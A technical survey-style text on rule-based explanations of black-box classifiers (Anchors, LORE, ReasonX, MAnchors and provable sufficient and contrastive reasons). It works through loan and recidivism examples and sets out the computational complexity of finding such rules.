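Two anchors can apply to the same person but give opposite decisions. With a precision threshold of 0.7, for example, Anchors could explain one applicant's refusal by "no guarantor" and another's approval by "sufficient income and a steady job", each with a precision of 0.75. Someone with a sufficient income and a steady job but no guarantor meets the conditions of both rules, so one rule must be wrong about them. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision. If one occurred, they would alert the user and perhaps suggest a higher threshold.

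In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the 2018 setup with four types of model. They generated an anchor for every validation case and used a logic solver to find conflicts, which are pairs of rules that give different decisions but can apply to the same case. They found conflicts in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The table shows conflicts as a percentage of all pairs of rules that give different decisions.

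| Dataset | Model | Rules | Conflicting pairs | Share of pairs | Conditions in longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Boosted trees | 333 | 87 | 0.31% | 17 |
| Reoffending | Random forest | 321 | 65 | 0.25% | 17 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 196 | 735 | 7.81% | 12 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 341 | 150 | 0.52% | 17 |
| Loans | Boosted trees | 260 | 384 | 2.47% | 15 |
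| Loans | Random forest | 278 | 207 | 1.18% | 15 |
| Loans | Logistic regression | 50 | 54 | 9.38% | 14 |
| Loans | Neural network | 159 | 66 | 1.07% | 16 |
| Income | Boosted trees | 565 | 3,195 | 4.03% | 14 |
| Income | Random forest | 558 | 2,534 | 3.27% | 13 |
| Income | Logistic regression | 378 | 2,788 | 7.86% | 13 |
| Income | Neural network | 597 | 3,212 | 3.61% | 14 |

These figures count pairs of rules, not people. The solver excluded contradictions within one feature, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, but not contradictions between features, such as an unmarried husband, so some of the conflicts may involve only people who cannot exist. Still, even with a precision threshold of 0.95, an applicant can meet every condition of a published rule for approval and be refused, which would be good grounds for complaint.

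Siala and colleagues' loan data give little support to their suggestion that more accurate models produce fewer conflicts. The logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy (83.5%) but the largest share of conflicts, while the neural network had the lowest accuracy (82.5%) and the smallest share.

### Very long rules

The last column of the table points to another weakness. A rule with 17 conditions probably describes hardly anyone besides the person it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues expected such rules in two situations. The first is when a case lies near the decision boundary, where almost any change flips the decision. Their example is a married factory worker whom a model assigned to the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor had nine conditions, including race, sex, country and an age between 28 and 37. A reader learns little from it except that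 the decision was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases.

The other situation is when the decision is rare. If a model flags 1% of cases as fraud, the empty rule for "fraud" has a precision of 0.01, and added conditions have to raise this to 0.95. For the other 99% of cases, the empty rule already has a precision of 0.99, which is enough. So the people with the most unusual outcomes, who may most want a reason, tend to get the most unwieldy rules.

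### Anchors for text

For text, a rule lists words whose presence is supposed to be enough for the decision. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) analyses the released code, which differs from the 2018 description. By default, the code looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the widest coverage, and it replaces each word outside the anchor, with probability ½, by a placeholder. The paper studies an idealised version that checks every possible anchor, and confirms the main results by running the released code.

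An anchor can omit a word that the model requires. Suppose a model rates a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor consists of both words. But if a review contains "very" five times, the chance that the placeholder replaces all five is 1/32, so the rule "good" alone has a precision of 31/32, or 0.97, and passes the threshold. With four occurrences, its precision would be 15/16, or 0.94, and it would fail. The precision of 0.97 applies only to altered copies of the review with five occurrences, so it is misleading for other reviews. A reader who sees the anchor "good" will expect a positive rating for any review with that word, but the model rejects every one that lacks "very".

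For linear models, which add up a weight for each word, the idealised search first picks the words with the largest positive contributions, adjusted for how rare each word is in the collection. The real code followed this order only loosely. On three sets of reviews, the overlap between the anchor and the predicted words (the Jaccard coefficient again) averaged 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32. These averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 for reviews that the model classified with less than 75% confidence. When the model is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the code picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues also prove that the idealised search never includes a word that the model ignores, but show that the real code sometimes does.

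### Saving time by reusing earlier rules

Anchors is slow when each query is expensive. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 0.2 seconds per explanation for boosted trees on income data, but 513 seconds for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they used to classify film reviews. (*ReasonX* (2026), which reads its rules from a decision tree, was ten to a hundred times faster than Anchors on tables.)

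MAnchors, a modified version of Anchors, stores a half-finished rule from each search, with a precision of about 0.8. When a new case arrives, it finds the most similar earlier case and replaces the stored conditions with their closest equivalents in the new one. A rule about the word "best" might become a rule about "nice". MAnchors then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule passes the threshold. For Llama 2, this cut the average time to 59 seconds, which was 8.74 times faster, and used 87% fewer samples. For the other five combinations of task and model, the search was between 1.69 and 2.11 times faster.

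Starting from a borrowed rule tends to produce longer rules. For Llama 2, the average length rose from 4.3 words to 5.4 and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. This is to be expected, because the search can add conditions to a borrowed rule but never removes those that don't suit the new case. Yu and colleagues chose their settings so that length would grow by less than 25%, and it grew by 24%. They also set δ to 0.6, which by the formula in their paper requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold. Borrowing also means that the reason an applicant receives can depend on whose application the bank explained earlier, which they don't discuss.

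### Fixing the length and minimising the error

Koriche and colleagues reverse the problem. They set a maximum number of conditions, k, and look for the rule with the fewest errors. Their tool is a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution under given conditions and can prove that there is none better. It works on a fixed sample of cases that the model has already decided. For d yes/no features, a sufficient sample size is

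m ≥ (2/ε²) · (k ln d + ln(2/δ))

With 60 features, five conditions, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 4,800 cases. With high probability, the rule's error is then at most ε above a benchmark set by the best rule of that length. But this guarantee holds only on average over the cases to be explained, as Koriche and colleagues stress, so the rule for one applicant may be much worse.

The solver also minimises total mistakes rather than maximising precision. It treats the rule as a complete model that gives the opposite decision whenever the conditions fail, so it counts both the cases the rule wrongly covers and those it misses. For the loan applicant, "no guarantor" makes five mistakes over the 16 combinations, two wrong refusals and three missed ones. "High debt and no guarantor" also makes five, all missed refusals. The two rules therefore tie, although the second has a precision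 of 1 and the first only 0.75. A simplified version counts only the wrongly covered cases, which would correctly favour the second rule.

With a limit of five conditions, the full version had a lower average error than Anchors on all 25 datasets. On COMPAS, for example, its error was 0.09, compared with 0.59 for Anchors. The full version reached the 60-second time limit on 15 of the datasets, while Anchors took less than a second. The simplified version needed under 20 seconds on 22 datasets but made slightly more errors on most of them.

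The figures for Anchors are hard to believe, however. On one credit dataset its average error was 0.97, which would mean that its rules were nearly always wrong. Koriche and colleagues explain that Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a decision the model had not made, which the definition of an anchor does not allow. They also report setting the bandit's tolerance to 99%. If that means an ε of 0.99 instead of 0.1, the search would have accepted almost any candidate. To create test cases, they split each numeric feature into three bins, made each bin a separate yes/no feature, and set all of these at random, so a flower's petals could impossibly be short, medium and long at once. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method gives better rules for real applicants.

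## Reading a rule from a small decision tree fitted near the case

Anchors builds its rule one condition at a time. LORE, by Guidotti and colleagues, instead fits a small decision tree to the black box's decisions on cases near the applicant. The branch the applicant follows becomes the rule. Branches that end in the opposite decision show what would have had to be different.

### From sampled cases to a tree

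LORE fits its tree to about 1,000 cases from its genetic algorithm, but a much smaller sample is enough for the loan applicant, who has a steady job and nothing else. Take the 11 combinations that differ from the applicant's in at most two features. The model approves 4 of them and refuses 7. A tree-growing algorithm asks one question at a time, each time choosing the one that best separates approvals from refusals. A common measure of how mixed a group is, with p as its share of approvals, is the entropy

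H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone in the group gets the same decision and 1 when half are approved. The 11 cases start at 0.95. Asking about the job lowers the average to 0.63, asking about the guarantor lowers it to 0.67, and asking about income or debt lowers it only to 0.91. So the tree asks about the job first. Continuing in the same way gives this tree (debt and income tie for the third question, and debt goes first here):

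- No steady job: refuse
- Steady job
  - Guarantor: approve
  - No guarantor
    - High debt: refuse (the applicant ends up here)
    - Low debt
      - Insufficient income: refuse
      - Sufficient income: approve

The applicant's branch gives the factual rule, which accounts for the actual decision: "steady job, no guarantor and high debt, so refuse".

To find the counterfactual rules, LORE takes every branch that ends in the other decision and counts the conditions the applicant fails. The branch "steady job and guarantor" has one such condition, and the branch that requires low debt and a sufficient income has two. LORE keeps only the branches with the lowest count, so the applicant learns about "with a guarantor, approved" but not about the other route.

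The count also does not reflect the size of a change. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The tree yields two counterfactual rules, one requiring an income above 900 and the other a job other than clerk. Each changes one condition, so LORE treats a small raise and a new occupation as equally easy.

### A wrong tree and an idle condition

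The loan tree predicts refusal for everyone without a steady job, but the model approves such people if they have a sufficient income and low debt. Two combinations of features fit this description, and neither is in the sample because they differ from the applicant's in three or four features. The tree therefore matches the model on all 11 sampled cases but on only 14 of the 16 possible ones.

The applicant's own rule has a different fault. It never gives a wrong answer, but it includes an unnecessary condition, that the applicant has a steady job. Both the model and the tree refuse everyone with high debt and no guarantor, whether they have a steady job or not. Dropping the job condition would leave the precision at 1 and double the coverage from 0.125 to 0.25. The condition is there only because the tree asks about the job first, as the best first question for the whole sample, and every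 branch includes the questions above it. An applicant who reads the rule may well conclude that having a job counted against them.

A better sample would correct the first fault but not necessarily the second. Even a tree that copied the model perfectly could have the job as its first condition. Idle conditions are fairly easy to find in a small tree by removing a condition and checking whether everyone who meets the remaining ones still gets the same decision. *ReasonX* still keeps the whole branch, partly because a case can have several equally good short rules, as the loan applicant does.

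### Right on average, wrong about the applicant

The usual check on such a tree is its local fidelity. If c is the tree, f the black box and Z the set of sampled cases, then

local fidelity = (number of cases z in Z with c(z) = f(z)) / (number of cases in Z)

Bobek and Nalepa use "local fidelity" more narrowly, for agreement on only the cases that meet the rule's conditions. The tree gives all those cases the same decision, so if local fidelity is calculated as the simple share of them that agree, it equals the rule's precision on them. Local fidelity figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

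A tree with high average fidelity can still be wrong about the person who asked for the explanation. Suppose the loan tree stopped after its questions about the job and the guarantor. It would match the model on 10 of the 11 sampled cases, a fidelity of 0.91. The exception is someone with a sufficient income, low debt and a steady job but no guarantor, whom the model approves and the tree refuses. If that person asked for an explanation, the tree would give a reason for a refusal that never happened. This error can occur even though LORE fits a new tree for each person, because its genetic algorithm penalises exact copies of the case, so the case may be missing from the tree's training data.

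Guidotti and colleagues measured how often this happens. On a German credit dataset, LORE's trees had an average fidelity of 0.988 but matched the black box's decision on the case itself only 92.5% of the time, so about one explanation in 13 was for a decision the black box had not made. On COMPAS, the figures were 0.992 and 94.2%. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which differs slightly from the share defined above. A single tree fitted to all the test cases did worse, matching the black box on 88.0% of the credit cases and 90.2% of the COMPAS cases. On COMPAS it also needed 12 levels of questions instead of about 5.

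The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. Guidotti and colleagues altered each case just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule and compared the tree's decision with the black box's. The two agreed only 59% of the time, averaged over all datasets and models. In the other 41%, someone who made the recommended change would have got the same decision as before. Agreement was better over all the sampled cases that met the counterfactual rules, with an F1 score of 0.76. The tree probably does worse on the altered cases because they lie just past its cut-point, where a small error in its boundary is enough to make it wrong. Anyone who can query the black box can check a recommendation with one query, and a lender should do so before sending it out.

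A tree can also have high fidelity but give no counterfactual rule. *ReasonX* includes a test on 100 applicants from another version of the German credit data, with a separate tree fitted near each one. The trees matched the black box on 95% of sampled cases, but 35 applicants got no counterfactual rule, probably because the samples were too narrow to reach the decision boundary.

### Merged trees and slanted conditions

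*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of LORE designed to produce rules that vary less from one run to the next. It fits trees to several separately generated neighbourhoods and merges the trees into one, which reduces the effect of chance in any single sample. It also starts again if the tree is wrong about the case itself, and withholds a counterfactual case if the black box's output doesn't confirm it. An explanation took about five minutes on average, though the researchers had not optimised the program for speed.

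LUX, by Bobek and Nalepa, lets a tree use conditions that combine two features. An ordinary tree compares one feature with a fixed number. If a lender refuses everyone whose debt exceeds half their income, the boundary is a slanted line, and an ordinary tree can only approximate it with a staircase of conditions on debt and income. LUX can represent it with a single condition, "debt is more than 0.5 × income". At each step, it fits a straight line to the two most important features and uses that line if it separates the decisions better than the best ordinary condition. Bobek and Nalepa stop at two features so that they can show the conditions on a scatterplot, because they find such conditions hard to understand as text.

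LUX also multiplies the drop in entropy from each question by the feature's importance, such as its average absolute SHAP value. This happens to remove the idle condition from the loan applicant's rule. The average over the 11 sampled cases is 0.23 for the guarantor and 0.18 for the job, so their scores are 0.27 × 0.23 = 0.062 and 0.32 × 0.18 = 0.058. The tree's first question is now about the guarantor, and its second is about debt or income. If the second is about debt, the applicant's rule becomes "no guarantor and high debt, so refuse". The two scores are close, so a slightly different sample could put the job first again.

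For time series, such as heart recordings, a tree would have to treat every time point as a separate feature. PHAR, a method from 2025, instead converts feature attributions from LIME or SHAP into rules. Each condition gives a stretch of time and a range of values, so the rule shows where in the recording the relevant signal occurred.

### Counterfactual rules that nobody can act on

Guidotti and colleagues give an example from COMPAS in which the rule for "high risk" is that the defendant is at most 39, African-American and a repeat offender. The counterfactual rules are an age above 40 or a different race. Neither helps the defendant, but a judge or auditor would want to know that a different race leads to a different score, provided that this also holds for the black box.

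The 2022 version of LORE therefore accepts a list of features that cannot change, or can change in only one direction, and discards counterfactual rules that violate these constraints. This can also add options that the original version leaves out. If the loan applicant has nobody to act as guarantor, the constraint "no guarantor" eliminates the branch that requires one change. The branch that requires two changes is then the best one left, and the applicant learns that low debt and a sufficient income would lead to approval.

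Some features must change together. A loan's amount in euros cannot rise while its amount in dollars stays the same, and an applicant who needs three years to get a degree will be three years older. Holding individual features constant cannot express these links. *ReasonX* lets users write them as equations or inequalities. It also treats each branch of a tree as a set of inequalities, and a constraint solver looks for cases that satisfy all these constraints.

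In a small example from the paper, a tree gives the desired decision if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5, and both features of the case equal 2. If x₁ cannot change, the solver combines x₁ = 2 with the branch condition and returns x₂ ≥ 3. If the user asks for the smallest change, it returns x₂ = 3. Users can also query two models at once. If a second model requires a sum of at least 6, the answer that satisfies both is x₂ ≥ 4.

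Querying two models is useful because lenders retrain theirs. To imitate this, *ReasonX* fits one tree to each half of a dataset on income. For one person, the first tree predicts a high income if capital gains exceed 5,095.5, and the second does so if they exceed 5,119. If that person's capital gains rose to 5,100, only the first tree would predict a high income.

The solver's answers depend on how accurately the tree matches the model. Suppose the loan applicant has no guarantor and could earn a sufficient income only by leaving the steady job for better-paid temporary work. In the loan tree, the remaining route to approval requires both the steady job and the income, so the solver finds no answer. But the model would approve this applicant if they took the temporary work and had low debt, because it doesn't require a steady job from people with a sufficient income and low debt. The tree's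 mistake about people without a steady job didn't affect the factual rule, but here it causes the solver to miss a real way to get the loan.

The tree's depth can also affect the results. *ReasonX* tests for bias by fixing every feature except sex and checking whether the decision can change. For a boosted-tree model of income, the decision could change for 6.9% of 1,000 people with a three-level surrogate and 4.8% with a five-level one. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the surrogate.

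*ReasonX* also compares its counterfactual cases with those of DiCE, which searches for altered cases by querying the black box directly. With a three-level tree, ReasonX's nearest cases were on average 0.065 away from the original and DiCE's were at least 0.82 away, on a scale where changing one feature across its whole range counts as 1. However, ReasonX measures the distance to the tree's boundary, and the comparison does not include how often the black box confirmed the change, which LORE's 59% suggests is important.

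### ReasonX compared with Anchors

*ReasonX* also compares its method with Anchors on 100 people from the income data. The black box was the same kind of boosted-tree model. In this test, ReasonX used one surrogate tree for the whole model instead of fitting a tree near each person. The surrogate agreed with the black box on 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the tree's depth. The table shows the results for a precision threshold of 0.95.

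| Method | People who received a rule | Precision | Coverage | Conditions per rule | Seconds per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100% | 0.930 | 0.174 | 2.66 | 0.303 |
| ReasonX, 3 levels | 70% | 0.979 | 0.694 | 2.97 | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, 4 levels | 71% | 0.982 | 0.667 | 3.03 | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, 5 levels | 76% | 0.988 | 0.602 | 4.00 | 0.010 |

ReasonX looks much better than Anchors on precision, coverage and speed, but the averages cover different people. Anchors gave everyone a rule, while ReasonX gave none to people whom its tree misclassified or whose branch agreed with the black box too rarely. Their decisions are probably the hardest to explain. Lowering the agreement threshold to 0.80 raised the share of people who received a rule to between 81% and 92%, but reduced precision and coverage.

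The branches of a tree never overlap, so average coverage can be as high as 0.694 only if a single branch covers at least 69% of everyone and supplies the rule for most of the people who received one. About three quarters of the people in this dataset have a low income, so one broad rule for "low income" can easily be precise. Such a rule describes the model as a whole more than it explains any one person's decision.

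The precision figures also come from different sources, as Anchors' are the software's own estimates and ReasonX's come from statistics stored in the tree. The times exclude preparation such as training models. Once a good tree exists, looking up a rule is much faster than searching for one, which would suit a lender with thousands of decisions to explain. But the lender would still need another method for the 24% to 30% of people who got no rule at this threshold. A test of whether trees give better local rules than Anchors would have to fit a tree near each person and score both methods on the same people and the same sample.

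## Proving a rule from the model itself, and what the proof costs

Anchors, LORE and similar methods build their rules only from a model's decisions on sampled cases, so the rules can have exceptions that the samples missed. Someone who has the model itself, with every split in its trees or every weight in its network, can prove that a rule has no exceptions. A lender's developers have this access, as does an auditor if the lender hands over the model, but a refused applicant does not.

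### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Many papers call it an abductive explanation. To write this as a formula, let x be the case, f the model and S a set of features, and let (x_S; z_rest) be the case that takes the features in S from x and all other features from z. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call S sufficient if

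f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible case z

The set of all features always passes this test, which is why a useful reason must also be minimal: it stops being sufficient as soon as any one feature leaves it. The refused loan applicant, who has a steady job and nothing else, has two sufficient reasons, {D, G} and {I, G}. "High debt and no guarantor" and "insufficient income and no guarantor" therefore each have a precision of 1 under any sampling distribution. (An anchor is the sampled counterpart, with a lower threshold and an estimate in place of a proof.)

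A minimal reason isn't always the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. Fixing the second and third together guarantees the decision, and neither is enough alone, so the pair is minimal. But fixing only the first feature also guarantees the decision.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual way to find a minimal reason. The algorithm starts with all features fixed at the applicant's values and tries to free them one by one. Each time, a solver looks for a case that agrees with the applicant on the features still fixed but gets the other decision. If there is no such case, the feature stays free. If there is one, the algorithm fixes the feature again and moves on. For the loan applicant, the steps are:

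| Feature to free | Still fixed | Can the model approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | D=0, J=1, G=0 | no | I stays free |
| D | J=1, G=0 | yes, if I=1 and D=1 | D stays fixed |
| J | D=0, G=0 | no | J stays free |
| G | D=0 | yes, if J=1 and G=1 | G stays fixed |

This gives {D, G}. Trying D before I gives {I, G}, so whether the applicant hears about debt or income depends on the order, much as it depends on tie-breaking in Anchors. Both results omit the steady job, which the small tree fitted near this applicant kept in its rule.

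One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds cases to check. Freeing D broke the guarantee while J was still fixed, so freeing D would also break it with J free. A model with n features therefore takes n solver calls.

The solver is often a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In the first row of the table, the formula combines D=0, J=1 and G=0 with the condition that the model approves. No values satisfy it, and the solver can establish this without listing every combination. A real model has to be translated into logic first. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) shows how to do this for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Each path through a tree becomes a statement, for example that if age is above one threshold and income is below another, the tree outputs a particular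 number. The solver then works with all these statements together.

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) tested this approach on 32 datasets. For one dataset with nine features, the random forest had 8,288 nodes. Each explanation took nine solver calls, one per feature. On average, about six calls proved that a feature could be left out of the reason and three found a counterexample, so a typical reason had three conditions. An explanation took about 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 for Anchors.

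### Contrastive reasons and how the two kinds fit together

A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that can change the decision while all the others keep their values. In the notation above, a set S can do this if

f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for at least one case z

The loan applicant has two contrastive reasons, {G} and {I, D}, one for each way to get approved. A contrastive reason gives the same information as a counterfactual when the features are yes/no, but for numeric features a counterfactual also gives the new values.

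Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If it missed one, all the features in that contrastive reason would be free to change, and changing them could flip the decision. Conversely, fixing at least one feature from every contrastive reason guarantees the decision, because any change that flips it has to include all the features of some contrastive reason. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal sets that "hit", or share a feature with, every contrastive reason, and the contrastive reasons are the minimal sets that hit every sufficient reason. Here, {D, G} and {I, G} are the only minimal sets that hit both {G} and {I, D}.

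Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, describe this duality as a basis for listing all of a decision's explanations. It also helps find the smallest sufficient reason, which the deletion algorithm is not guaranteed to find. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), methods for this search for the smallest hitting set. For the loan applicant, the search could begin with no features fixed. The solver finds that adding a guarantor leads to approval, which gives the contrastive reason {G}. The smallest set that hits it is {G}, so the search fixes G and runs the solver again. The solver then finds that changing income and debt leads to approval, which gives {I, D}. The smallest sets that hit both contrastive reasons have two features. When the search fixes one of these, say {D, G}, the solver finds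 no counterexample, so {D, G} is a sufficient reason. No smaller one exists because every sufficient reason has to hit both contrastive reasons.

### From exact values to intervals

A sufficient reason fixes features at their exact values in the case, which makes it a poor rule when a feature is numeric. "Income is £28,000 and there is no guarantor" describes hardly anyone. Izza and colleagues therefore widen each value into an interval after finding the reason. Their algorithm extends the interval step by step and uses the solver to check after each step whether the decision is still guaranteed.

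Their example is a model that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10. The final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional project and a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score from 7 up to but not including 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, and gets a B. The quiz mark of 5 and the project mark of 8 are a sufficient reason for the B. The project mark makes the score at least 8, and even perfect exam and homework marks would only bring the average to 8.5. The widened rule is that a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8 lead to a B. The upper limits are slightly below what the model allows because the algorithm widens the ranges in steps.

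Widening also avoids the fixed cut-points that limit Anchors. If a lender's model has an income threshold of £30,000, widening a rule's limit from £28,000 in steps of £500 stops at £29,500, because at £30,000 the solver finds an applicant whom the model approves. The rule now has nearly the same threshold as the model.

The order in which features are widened can change the rule, because widening the first can leave no room to widen the others. Suppose a model refuses anyone whose two debts add up to more than £10,000, and an applicant owes £8,000 on each. If the first debt is widened first, its range can extend down to just over £2,000, but the second debt's range then cannot extend below £8,000. Widening the second debt first swaps these limits. Both rules are correct, but each makes one debt look much more critical than the other.

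For a categorical feature, the algorithm tries the remaining values one at a time. Izza and colleagues have a second model that flags a young adult with a red car as an accident risk. It would also flag a senior, or a blue, green or black car, so all of these can go into the rule. They report that widening the rule takes not much more computation than finding the reason.

### Rules that are too long or cover impossible cases

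If a rule must hold for every possible combination, even one far-fetched exception means adding another condition. Bassan, Huang and Katz write that critics often find such rules rigid, and that the rules can become excessively large or uninformative.

One reply is to allow some exceptions. A set S is a probabilistic sufficient reason with threshold δ if

P( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

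This probability is the same as a rule's precision, but the aim now is to calculate it from the model. If all combinations are equally likely and δ is 0.7, {G} is enough for the loan applicant. But the reason again depends on a sampling distribution, as an anchor does.

Another reply is to give the solver constraints that exclude impossible cases. Siala and colleagues give the example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. In the loan model, suppose that nobody ever guarantees a loan for a person with high debt. Then high debt rules out both routes to approval, so {D} alone is a sufficient reason for rejection. If the user forgets a constraint, the reason may be longer than necessary but is still correct. A false constraint is more dangerous because it can make the proved rule wrong, as it would here if someone did guarantee a loan for a person with high debt.

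Constraints can also multiply the number of reasons. If a model records a loan's amount in both euros and dollars, a reason that uses the euro amount can be rewritten with the dollar amount and still cover the same possible cases. A reason with ten such pairs would have 1,024 versions. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) deals with this by comparing the possible cases that reasons cover and keeping one reason from each equivalent group.

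The solver can also restrict itself to cases near the original. If it considers only applicants who differ from this one in at most one feature, "no guarantor" is a proved reason, because an applicant without a guarantor needs both a sufficient income and low debt to get a loan. The proof does not cover applicants who differ in more features. Most work on neural networks uses a similar restriction, limiting how much each pixel of an image may change. A reader who sees only the rule cannot tell how close to the original the cases had to be.

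### How hard each question is

Whether a proof is practical depends on how the computing time grows with the size of the model. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Deciding whether a rule has a counterexample is in NP for most models, because one query to the model checks a proposed counterexample. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem. The counterpart of NP, called coNP, contains claims that a single counterexample refutes, such as "this set is sufficient".

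Finding out whether a sufficient reason with at most five features exists is harder still, because even checking a guess is a coNP problem. Problems that combine guessing with this kind of check belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. If the reason only has to meet a probability threshold, checking a guess involves counting the cases that get each decision, which leads to the class NP^PP. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) note in *Additive Models Explained* that most researchers believe counting problems of this type are strictly harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

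The table combines results collected by Bassan, Huang and Katz; Koriche and Bounia; Marques-Silva, in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022); and Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025). Each result concerns a single decision. A tree ensemble is a random forest or a set of boosted trees.

| Task | Decision tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
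|---|---|---|---|
| Any minimal sufficient reason | polynomial | Dᵖ-complete for random forests | one NP-complete check per feature |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard for random forests | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest contrastive reason | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any minimal probabilistic reason | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Smallest probabilistic reason | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |
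| Approximating the smallest probabilistic reason | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

(Dᵖ problems combine an NP question with a coNP question. A minimal reason needs both, a proof that it is sufficient and a counterexample for each feature one might remove.)

For a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient, because it is sufficient if no branch ending in the other decision is compatible with the fixed values. With yes/no features, the smallest contrastive reason is also easy to find. It comes from the branch with the other decision on which the applicant fails the fewest conditions, which is how LORE picks its counterfactual rules. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder, because there are exponentially many sets of features to compare and no known shortcut avoids this, even for a tree that anyone can read.

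The last row is particularly discouraging. Listing all d features gives a reason at most d times as long as the smallest non-empty one. For decision trees and neural networks, guaranteeing even a factor of d^(1−α) is NP-hard for any α above 0. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much shorter reason than the full list of features.

Models made of if-then rules are no easier to explain than trees, even though they look easier. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding even one minimal sufficient reason for a set or list of rules is coNP-hard, even if every rule is short. Short contrastive reasons, however, are feasible to find for any model. With 60 yes/no features, there are 36,050 ways to change up to three of them, and each can be tested with a single query, without access to the model's structure.

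For tree ensembles, the time needed to compute an explanation depends on the number of trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that if this number is fixed, most types of explanation take polynomial time, but the smallest sufficient reason does not. The polynomial's exponent can grow with the number of trees, so the result helps with three trees but probably not with 400.

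Additive models are an exception. They score each feature separately and add up the scores, so one can work out how far each free feature could push the total toward the opposite decision. Suppose an applicant is 5 points above the approval threshold, and changing four features could lower the total by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 points respectively. Freeing the first two could lower it by at most 3 points, but freeing the third as well could lower it by 7, so the smallest sufficient reason fixes the third and fourth. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that finding the smallest reason takes polynomial time when each feature has a small fixed set of possible values. With continuous features, this remains true if the scores are smooth curves called splines, but the problem becomes coNP-hard if a neural network or a set of boosted trees computes each score.

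### Why allowing exceptions makes the search harder

A 95% guarantee is harder to find than a 100% one. The deletion algorithm relies on a guarantee that fails when some features are freed still failing when more are freed. This isn't always true of a 95% guarantee, because freeing another feature can raise the probability again. With debt, job and guarantor fixed, the loan applicant's refusal is certain. Freeing the guarantor lowers its probability to 0.5, freeing the job as well raises it to 0.75, and freeing the debt too lowers it to 0.56.

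An algorithm that frees one feature at a time can therefore stop too early. Suppose a model accepts an application if two documents agree on whether the applicant is self-employed, and in this case both have "yes". Each entry is sampled independently, with a 20% chance of "yes". If one entry is fixed at "yes", the other matches it only 20% of the time. If both are free, they agree 68% of the time, mostly because both are "no". With a threshold of 60%, freeing either entry alone fails, so the algorithm stops with both fixed, even though a rule with no conditions would have passed.

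*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) develops methods for several types of model, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. Koriche and Bounia mention a method for any black-box model, but it assumes that all combinations are equally likely and gives larger and less precise explanations.

### Easier for the whole model than for one decision

Bassan, Huang and Katz avoid this obstacle by considering global reasons, which only have to reach the threshold on average over all cases. They prove that this average never falls when a feature is added to the set. In the loan model, fixing the job as well as the debt lowers the figure for the steady-job applicant from 0.75 to 0.5, but raises it from 0.75 to 1 for people with high debt and no steady job. The average over all 16 combinations rises from 0.58 to 0.66. Freeing one feature at a time therefore leads to a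 minimal global reason.

The results depend on assumptions about the distribution. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that computes its own decisions in polynomial time. For decision trees, the search also takes polynomial time if the features are independent. The local version is NP-hard in both settings. If the distribution is a fixed dataset and the features are also independent, the smallest global reason can be approximated to within a constant factor.

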